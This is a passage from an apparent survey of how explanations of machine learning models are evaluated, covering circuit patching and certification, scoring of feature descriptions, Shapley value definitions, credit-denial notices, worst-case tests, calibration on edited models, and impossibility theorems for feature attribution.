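Some findings hold whichever replacement value is used. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Switching off certain heads returned it to ordinary addition, whether the researchers used zeros, averages or values chosen for each input. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for the backup heads that take over in GPT-2 when a main head fails. It tried four replacement values and measured how well two rankings separated the backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored between 0.603 and 0.753. Ranking them by their effect once the main heads were already disabled scored between 0.941 and 0.974. The second ranking was also less sensitive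 to the replacement value, probably because replacing a backup with any value has little effect until the main head fails.

Some researchers now treat the replacement as part of the claim. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates a circuit together with its patching setting. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests fixed sets of heads under removal and both directions of patching, without assuming that one circuit is right for all of these interventions.

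### Circuits with a certificate

Testing several replacement values still covers only a sample of the possible values. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses verifiers to prove that a circuit matches its model throughout a region, and defines two kinds of guarantee.

A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance *δ* of the full model's for every input **z** in a region *Z*, with the activations outside the circuit fixed at chosen values *α*:

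‖*f*\_*C*(**z** | *α*) − *f*\_*G*(**z**)‖ ≤ *δ* for every **z** in *Z*.

Here *f*\_*C* is the circuit's output and *f*\_*G* is the full network's. A circuit is patching-robust if the input stays at a reference example **x** and the replacement values vary instead:

‖*f*\_*C*(**x** | *α*) − *f*\_*G*(**x**)‖ ≤ *δ* for every *α* that inputs in *Z* can produce.

For example, suppose a network computes 2*x* + max(0, *x* − 1), and the proposed circuit is just the first term. At *x* = 1 the second term is zero, so replacing it with zero causes no error. But if the input can range from 0.9 to 1.1, the circuit isn't input-robust at a tolerance of 0.05, because at 1.1 the network outputs 2.3 and the circuit outputs 2.2. It isn't patching-robust at that tolerance either. Inputs in this range give the second term values from 0 to 0.1, and patching in 0.1 while holding *x* at 1 changes the output from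 2 to 2.1.

A verifier normally handles one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of its circuit into one larger network, which they call a siamese encoding. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, the activations outside the circuit are constants in the copy, and the verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs. For patching robustness, the copy receives the reference example, while the full network receives any input in the region and passes its activations outside the circuit to the copy.

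The search starts with the whole network and tries removing each component in turn, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the guarantee. Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same search using ordinary tests on sampled inputs, running both on four small image networks. The components were single neurons for handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the rest. Robustness in these tables is the share of circuits, out of about 100, that satisfy the guarantee. The first table covers input robustness, with zeros as replacement values.

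| Images | Robust: sampled, certified | Average size: sampled, certified | Seconds: sampled, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5%, 100% | 16.5, 19.2 | 0.23, 2,971 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2%, 100% | 12.6, 15.8 | 0.31, 612 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6%, 100% | 28.9, 29.6 | 0.11, 991 |
| Taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5%, 100% | 5.8, 6.8 | 0.01, 180 |

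The second is for patching robustness, and compares circuits found with zeros, averages and certificates.

| Images | Robust: zero, mean, certified | Average size: zero, mean, certified | Seconds for certified search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 46.4%, 33.3%, 100% | 65.1, 64.1, 65.6 | 5,409 |
| Handwritten digits | 58.0%, 55.7%, 100% | 20.0, 19.2, 17.0 | 715 |
| Traffic signs | 38.0%, 40.5%, 100% | 32.6, 33.4, 34.3 | 2,907 |
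| Taxiing aircraft | 57.1%, 63.3%, 100% | 5.8, 5.4, 5.4 | 176 |

The 100% figures are true by construction, because the search never accepts a circuit without a proof, so the sizes are more informative. Most circuits certified over a whole region were only slightly larger than those from the ordinary searches, and for digits the patching-robust ones were smaller on average. The ordinary searches had therefore often kept about the right number of components but the wrong ones. Neither zeros nor averages did reliably better. The certified searches were much slower, taking between three minutes and an hour and a half, while the searches with zeros or averages took under a second.

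A circuit can also contain unnecessary parts even though removing any one of them breaks it. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which a network's output is 1 when an odd number of its units are 1. Three of the units hold *x*₂, *x*₁ and *x*₁, which together compute *x*₂ because the two copies of *x*₁ cancel. Removing one copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a smaller circuit that works. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search can't stop at such a circuit if it certifies both kinds of robustness at once, if the region for replacements includes the region for inputs, and if any mixture of activations from different inputs counts as possible.

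These certificates still depend on *Z* and *δ*. Certificates for input robustness also depend on the replacement values, so a circuit certified with zeros could fail with averages. The regions contain small changes to pixels, whereas replacing "John" with "Gary" changes a model's input much more.

### Descriptions of neurons and features

Researchers also explain single components in words, such as "responds to pets" for a neuron. Because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, researchers often describe the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature, with nearly all of them zero for any given text.

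*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) explains how language models can write and test descriptions of features at scale. One model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description, and a second model uses the description to predict the feature's activity on test texts. In simulation scoring, the second model predicts a value for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In detection, it only predicts whether a text activates the feature. In fuzzing, it receives a text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

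The edits here are a choice of test texts. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that responds only to pets. Their test images are a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The first three activate the neuron and the last three are near misses. Suppose we add three random images: a car, a bridge and a lamp. This is how often each description correctly predicts whether the neuron is active:

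| Description | Top-activating | Random | Near misses | Top and random | Top and near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 83% |
| Pet (correct) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

"Animal" ties with the correct description and beats "dog" when the test uses top-activating and random images, but it comes last when near misses replace the random images.

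Simulation scores are usually computed on a mix of top-activating and random texts. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well this mix detects descriptions that are too broad. They took a correct description, doubled the number of inputs it applied to by adding random ones, and checked whether the correlation score fell by at least 0.001. It did for 99.92% of neurons when inputs were drawn evenly from the whole dataset, but for only 60.26% when they used 25 top-activating inputs and 25 random ones. Using real broader categories instead of random additions gave essentially the same results.

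Random inputs rarely include the ones that would show that a description is too broad. If a neuron responds to 0.1% of inputs and the description wrongly covers another 0.1%, the chance that 25 random inputs include at least one of those wrongly covered is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.5%. Drawing evenly from the whole dataset avoids sampling bias but requires many inputs, since Paulo and colleagues estimate that a typical feature is active in less than 0.01% of texts. Collecting near misses would require fewer inputs, but someone would have to decide how close an input must be to count as one.

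A description also depends on the texts used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the examples with the strongest activations tend to be specific and accurate about those examples but miss weaker activations. Sampling across all levels of activation covers more but can produce descriptions too broad to be informative.

Benchmarks use different mixes of texts. *SAEBench* (2025) tests each feature on ten random texts, two top-activating ones, and two sampled with a preference for stronger activations. If none of the random texts activates the feature, a judge that always answered "no" would be right on ten of the 14 texts, or 71%. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) draws its active texts evenly from ten levels of activation.

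Even when the method is fixed, a score can depend more on which texts are drawn than on the feature being scored. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored features of two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency and values around 0 mean none.

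| What changed | Simulation, two models | Detection, two models | Fuzzing, two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Source of the texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

For simulation and detection, rewording a description barely mattered, but drawing new texts from the same source changed the ranking of features almost completely. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores stayed fairly steady, which hid the change in ranking. The type of sparse autoencoder, which such scores are often meant to compare, accounted for much less of the variation than these choices did. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that a change of source is harder to interpret, since a feature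 for computer code may deserve a different score on Wikipedia. That doesn't explain the poor agreement between two collections of general web text.

The way evaluators prepare the texts can also reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2. In texts that activate a feature, the software marks only the strongly active tokens, 1.9 on average. In the other texts it marks random tokens, 3.6 on average, because it sets their number by counting weakly active tokens as well. A rule that counts only the marks, without using the description, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of text, when given the number used for inactive texts. Language models that had read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time. A similar rule that was not given the number scored 90.2% on 500 new features,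 compared with 84.4% for the language models.

This doesn't show that the language models were counting marks. Chen retested only one stored scorer with the difference in marks removed, and its score didn't change. He also doesn't claim that published rankings of features are wrong. In a separate test on ordinary passages, another model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right description and 0.013 when it was given another feature's. Descriptions can therefore contain real information, but a fuzzing score of 84% is weak evidence that they do when a rule that doesn't use them scores higher. *Semantic Regexes* avoids this particular flaw by marking inactive texts in the same pattern as active ones.

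All these scores test whether a description predicts when a feature is active, not what the feature does to the output. When Paulo and colleagues switched on one feature in a Gemma model, the model wrote words about reputation. No simple description of the input predicts when this feature is active, and its detection score is only 0.6. A description of its effect does much better if the evaluator edits the activation and reads what the model writes. The activation-reading tools showed the reverse pattern. They often named the right feature of a prompt but did not improve predictions of what an edit would do.

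## Grounds for choosing one neighborhood over another

The no free lunch theorem implies that an explanation simpler than its model will be wrong in some neighborhood, but an evaluator may have good reason to care more about one neighborhood than another.

### Following the data

The most natural reason for choosing a set of edits is that they resemble the inputs the model receives in practice. Mayne and colleagues gave this reason for objecting to impossible patients, irrelevant insertions and questions about the weight of a dollar bill. Researchers have debated it most in work on Shapley values, which depend on what replaces the missing features.

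Suppose the features in a subset *S* keep their values *x*\_*S*. There are two common ways to define the model's output when it has only those features:

conditional: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*\_*S* = *x*\_*S*]

interventional: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*\_*S*, *X*\_rest)].

The conditional version fills in the other features from records that share the values in *S*, while the interventional version fills them in from all records, whether or not the resulting combination makes sense.

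Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that outputs feature 1 and ignores feature 2. In the data, the two features are always equal, and half the records have 0 for both and half have 1 for both. Here are the values of *v* for a record with 1 for both:

| Features kept | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
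| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Feature 2's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it joins first and when it joins second. With conditional values, this average is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, the same as feature 1's, even though the model never uses feature 2. With interventional values, feature 2 gets 0 and feature 1 gets 0.5.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is the right one. Only the numbers typed into the model cause its output, and anyone can type in any combination of age and income, regardless of how the two are related in the world. The usual objection is that interventional values require running the model on records that can't exist, here (1, 0) and (0, 1), where its output may be arbitrary.

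But in this example, only the impossible records show which feature the model uses. On real records, "the output equals feature 1" and "the output equals feature 2" are both always right, so a test confined to real data can't distinguish them. The difference would matter if the two features stopped having the same value, for instance because applicants learned to manipulate one of them.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither version is right in general. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional values also gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model. That is a mistake when explaining what the model computes, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model is using other features as a stand-in for one the developer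 removed, such as race.

Their two main experiments support opposite conclusions. In the first, hypothetical loan applicants changed up to ten features to their average values, starting with the ones an attribution ranked highest. The predicted odds of default fell much further when interventional values set the ranking. This was guaranteed because in a linear model the interventional value of feature *i* is *β*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ), its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the model's score falls when the applicant moves that feature to its average.

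The second experiment simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also give credit to correlated genes that the model left out. Here the researcher wants to learn about biology and doesn't much care which genes this particular model used.

Other researchers have proposed intermediate versions. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for how changing one real feature can change another, which requires knowing the causal relations. For linear models, these values equal the interventional ones when features are correlated only because of a common cause. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) keeps the interventional approach but restricts it to realistic inputs. Many users never choose a version, because recent releases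 of widely used SHAP software default to the interventional one, as *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes.

The advice to "follow the data" suits someone studying the world through a model, or predicting how the model will behave on inputs like past ones, but it is poor advice for finding out which of two correlated features the model uses.

### Following the claim and its use

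If the right neighborhood depends on the question, an evaluator could start from what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. Shanklin and colleagues work this out in the most detail. They write a faithfulness test as

Faith(*e*) = *A*[ℓ(*ω*)], with *ω* drawn from *ν*.

Here *e* is the explanation and *ν* is the distribution of comparisons between the original input and edited ones. The rule ℓ assesses the model's response in each comparison, and *A* combines the assessments, usually by averaging. Comprehensiveness, for example, compares the original input only with a copy that has the rationale deleted, and its ℓ is the drop in the model's score. Shanklin and colleagues rebuild eight published tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The form doesn't cover tests that retrain the model, or searches that use the model's outputs to pick the most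 damaging edit.

They also construct a small case in which three of the tests disagree. A model with four features, all switched on, gives a score of 20. Switching off a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Three attributions each assign importance scores to the features, and the two features with the highest importance scores serve as that attribution's rationale.

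| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing a single feature, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, because most of feature 1's effect comes from its combination with the other features. An evaluator who used only infidelity and one who used only sufficiency would rank the first two attributions in opposite orders, and neither would have made a measurement error.

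Shanklin and colleagues consider three sources of such disagreement. Researchers might have rival concepts of faithfulness, measure the same quantity with different errors, or share a requirement that they haven't fully specified. They argue for the last. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behavior, but the evaluator has to decide what the explanation claims, over what range of inputs, and how strictly the claim must hold.

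A developer could choose whichever claim makes the explanation pass. This is a serious problem if the developer chooses after seeing the results, but less so if law, contract or professional practice has already set the explanation's purpose.

Measuring which version is most useful doesn't always identify the right one either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight definitions of Shapley values on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. No definition reliably made their decisions more accurate than having no explanation. Conditional values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, compared with 11% for interventional values, which was within the margin of error. Choosing the version that made users most confident would therefore not have reliably improved their accuracy. Standard scores for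 faithfulness and sparsity also didn't predict which explanations people found clear.

### What the rules on credit denials settle

Credit denial notices are a good test of this approach because the law specifies their purpose in some detail. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give the principal reasons for a denial. Under the official interpretation, those reasons must accurately describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored", and the lender may not omit a principal reason. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on applying this duty to complex algorithms, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty and the official interpretation still stand.

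The wording on factors "actually scored" seems to settle the dispute over Shapley values for these notices. A notice based on conditional values could give as a reason a feature that the model never received and so did not score, as with body mass index.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. It takes the difference between an applicant's score and the score of an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide that difference among factors such as credit history, and selects the factors with the largest shares. Whoever uses the procedure must choose the reference profile. Wells Fargo's illustration used an applicant at the favorable 75th percentile on every feature, but the procedure allows others.

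Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the lender denied the application, and applicants need to know where they fell short of approval rather than excellence. The official interpretation gives two example methods. One compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, but the other uses the average of all applicants, so the case for the threshold depends more on the notice's purpose than on the rules.

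The rules don't cover how to handle factors that interact. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilization (using much of one's available credit) together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The table also includes a variant in which either a short history or high utilization is enough to add the 4.

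| Factor | Shapley value, in both cases | Drop if corrected alone, when both are needed | Drop if corrected alone, when either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice limited to the top two reasons by Shapley value would list late payments and inquiries in both cases. When the penalty needs both factors, this omits the fact most useful to the applicant. If the utilization figure were a reporting error, correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

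Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't solve the problem. When both factors are needed, this ranking selects short history and high utilization, but correcting those two lowers the log-odds by only 4, while correcting utilization and late payments would lower them by 7. When either factor is enough, both score zero, just as "not good" and "dull" did under single deletions. Three sensible rules therefore produce three different notices for one applicant. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses Shapley values has to justify how they divide the joint effect, but offer no replacement.

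Starting from the claim and its use rules out some neighborhoods and supports a choice among others, but it can leave open a question that changes the answer.

### Demanding success in the worst case

An evaluator who averages over edits must decide how often each one comes up. A worst-case test avoids this, since an explanation fails if any allowed edit contradicts it. This kind of test is appealing when an attacker picks the edits or when a single mistake would do serious harm.

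The safest explanation is usually one that includes everything. If the claim is that the label won't change while the highlighted words stay in place, highlighting the entire text leaves nothing to edit, so the claim can't fail. Unfortunately, certified explanations tend to highlight more of the text as the region of allowed edits grows.

If a rationale has to guarantee the label under every allowed edit, it may have to include most of the review. Suppose a classifier adds up word scores and labels a review "negative" if the total is below 0. In a ten-word review, "dull" scores −5 and the other nine words score 0. An edit can replace any of those nine with words that score −1 or +1. If it replaces all nine at random, with equal chances of −1 and +1, the label stays "negative" 91% of the time, so "dull" alone is a fairly good explanation. But if an edit replaces just five of them with words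 that score +1, the total reaches 0 and the label changes. To guarantee the label, the rationale has to include "dull" and five words that score 0, such as "the". In a 100-word review where only "dull" has a nonzero score, it would have to include 96 words.

Worst-case tests can also favor an explanation that describes the model poorly at the input being explained. For *x*² between −1 and 1, the flat line at 0.5 has the smallest maximum error, but if the input is *x* = 0, that line is off by 0.5 there, while the flat line at 0 is exactly right.

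Capping the length of the explanation or limiting the region to plausible edits helps, but the evaluator is then choosing a neighborhood again. In a worst-case test, the evaluator no longer has to decide how common each edit is, but must still decide which edits to allow. In Shanklin and colleagues' terms, "worst case" is a choice of *A*, and it leaves *ν* almost as open as before.

### Requiring agreement between tests

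An evaluator who can't justify choosing one neighborhood might use several and trust only the explanations that pass in all of them. Basu and Chakraborty apply this rule to deletion and infill. If three tests each pass a wrong explanation 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will pass it only 0.8% of the time.

But the tests may share a fault, in which case the figure could be as high as 20%. For the toy classifier, the empty explanation scores 100% on single deletions, on paraphrases that keep both phrases, and on random insertions of a word such as "blue". Although these edits differ, none of them removes both phrases at once, so all three tests pass a false explanation.

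Requiring tests to agree can also reject a true explanation. On the toy classifier, the rationale "dull" passes a sufficiency test but fails a comprehensiveness test, because the two tests check different claims. Shanklin and colleagues argue that agreement is the right check when tests estimate the same quantity in different ways, for example by using two approximations of the same distribution of edits.

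It is better to choose tests that would fail for different reasons than to rely on a large number of them. For example, deletion shortens a text and infill keeps its length, so a result that holds under both is probably not due to length. To choose such tests, the evaluator needs some idea of what could go wrong.

### Calibrating tests on edited models

The other approaches all rely on argument to decide which test is best. An evaluator who already knows how a model reasons can instead check which test picks the right explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did this for seven tests of self-explanations in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*.

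They make two edited versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, a version edited to believe that she is a researcher answers no, and so does a version edited to believe that she is a lawyer. "No, she is a researcher" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good test, applied to the first version, should give this explanation a higher score than "No, she is a lawyer". The test's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs it gets right:

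*D* = (1/*n*) Σ 1[score of faithful explanation > score of unfaithful one].

Zaman and Srivastava mostly made the edits by putting the new facts in the prompt, and wrote the explanations to match. Their tasks included fact checking, analogies, counting objects of a given type, and multi-step reasoning questions. Each cell gives the result for Qwen 2.5 7B, then for Gemma 2 9B. CC-SHAP, which appears twice, checks whether the same input words matter for the answer and for the explanation.

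| Test | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554, 0.540 | 0.345, 0.898 | 0.551, 0.466 | 0.475, 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013, 0.077 | 0.008, 0.007 | 0.011, 0.011 | 0.005, 0.020 |
| Inserting random words | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 |
| Cutting the chain of thought short | 0.752, 0.416 | 0.501, 0.300 | 0.468, 0.286 | 0.490, 0.465 |
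| Replacing the chain with dots | 0.824, 0.280 | 0.554, 0.551 | 0.432, 0.266 | 0.515, 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes to the chain | 0.493, 0.405 | 0.580, 0.599 | 0.579, 0.417 | 0.440, 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing the chain | 0.561, 0.563 | 0.561, 0.509 | 0.609, 0.581 | 0.510, 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559, 0.598 | 0.318, 0.939 | 0.539, 0.506 | 0.490, 0.540 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable test. It significantly beat the chance score of 0.5 in five of eight cases, but never by more than 11 points. No test significantly beat chance on the multi-step questions. Replacing the chain of thought with dots looks like the best test of factual explanations on Qwen but the worst of the chain-of-thought tests on Gemma.

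The near-zero scores make simulatability and random insertion look worse than they are, because these tests usually give both explanations the same score and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Adding a tiny random number to each score would break the ties and raise the near-zero results to about 0.5 without making the tests any better. Zaman and Srivastava found that graded versions of the chain-of-thought tests beat yes-or-no versions everywhere, but some of this improvement comes only from breaking ties. For cutting the chain short on analogies, the result rose from 0.014 to 0.501, which is about what random guessing would achieve. For replacing the chain with dots on facts, it rose from 0.008 to 0.824, which is more than tie-breaking can explain.

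The method of editing also matters more than their summary suggests. When they changed facts in the model's weights instead of the prompt, the fact-checking results correlated at 0.91 with those from prompt edits, but that figure includes two tests that score close to zero under both methods. Among the other six tests, the correlation is −0.37, and the score for replacing the chain with dots falls from 0.824 to 0.459.

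Calibration is only as reliable as the evaluator's knowledge of the edited model. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the supposedly faithful explanation was less surprising to each model than the alternative. It nearly always was for facts, but less than half the time for analogies. CC-SHAP's score of 0.939 on analogies may therefore reflect agreement with the wrong labels. This check is also a kind of faithfulness test, and nobody has calibrated it.

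The results may also not carry over to ordinary models. A fact planted in a prompt is a single, explicit cause that someone can state in a sentence, unlike most of what drives a model's answers. Karvonen and colleagues similarly found that tools that had done well on implanted quirks failed to help with naturally occurring behavior. Failures probably carry over better than successes, since a test that can't detect a planted reason is unlikely to detect a subtler one. Even this isn't certain, because an edited model may respond oddly to the test's own edits.

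### Attributions and direct queries

All these grounds assume that a good enough test could certify an attribution as a guide to the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for some common methods and questions, the attribution can't provide that guidance by itself. The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the output minus the average output over some baseline inputs. It is also linear, so if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both requirements.
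- The model could be any of a rich class of functions, which includes networks of moderate size.
- Some of the baseline lies outside the neighborhood the user is asking about.

The user wants to know how the output changes as one feature varies near the input, and has two candidate answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls". Under these conditions, any rule for deciding between them from the attribution satisfies

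specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where the two terms are the rule's worst-case rates of being right when the first or the second candidate is true. A coin flip satisfies this with equality, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

Suppose a model predicts loan approval from income alone, with zero income as the baseline. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at the applicant's income minus the output at zero. That difference doesn't depend on whether the output rises or falls as income goes from $50,000 to $51,000. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any attribution score and any local behavior, the model class contains a model with both. This is more troubling than the no free lunch theorem, in which the failure can be far from the input.

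The result is narrower than some summaries imply, such as the one in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which says that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove are perfectly reliable for detecting sensitivity to small enough changes. It also describes the worst case over a class of models, and a trained network isn't an arbitrary member of that class.

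They therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. For changes within 10% of a feature's range, they tested whether each method could tell if raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

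Once someone has stated such a question precisely, they can skip the attribution and run the model. To find out whether an output depends on a feature, an evaluator can try *n* random values of it within a distance *δ*. Suppose the output can change by at most *L* per unit, and the evaluator cares about changes of size *ε*. Then the procedure never reports a dependence that isn't there, and it detects a real one with probability

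1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ.

For a 1% change in output, a 5% change in the feature and *L* = 1, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 queries.

This works because the question already specifies the neighborhood. A lender with ten factors and a fixed reference profile could run the model on all 1,024 combinations of the applicant's values and the reference values to learn exactly how the factors interact for that applicant. The applicant can't run the model and has only the notice, so the lender still has to decide which of those 1,024 results the notice should reflect.
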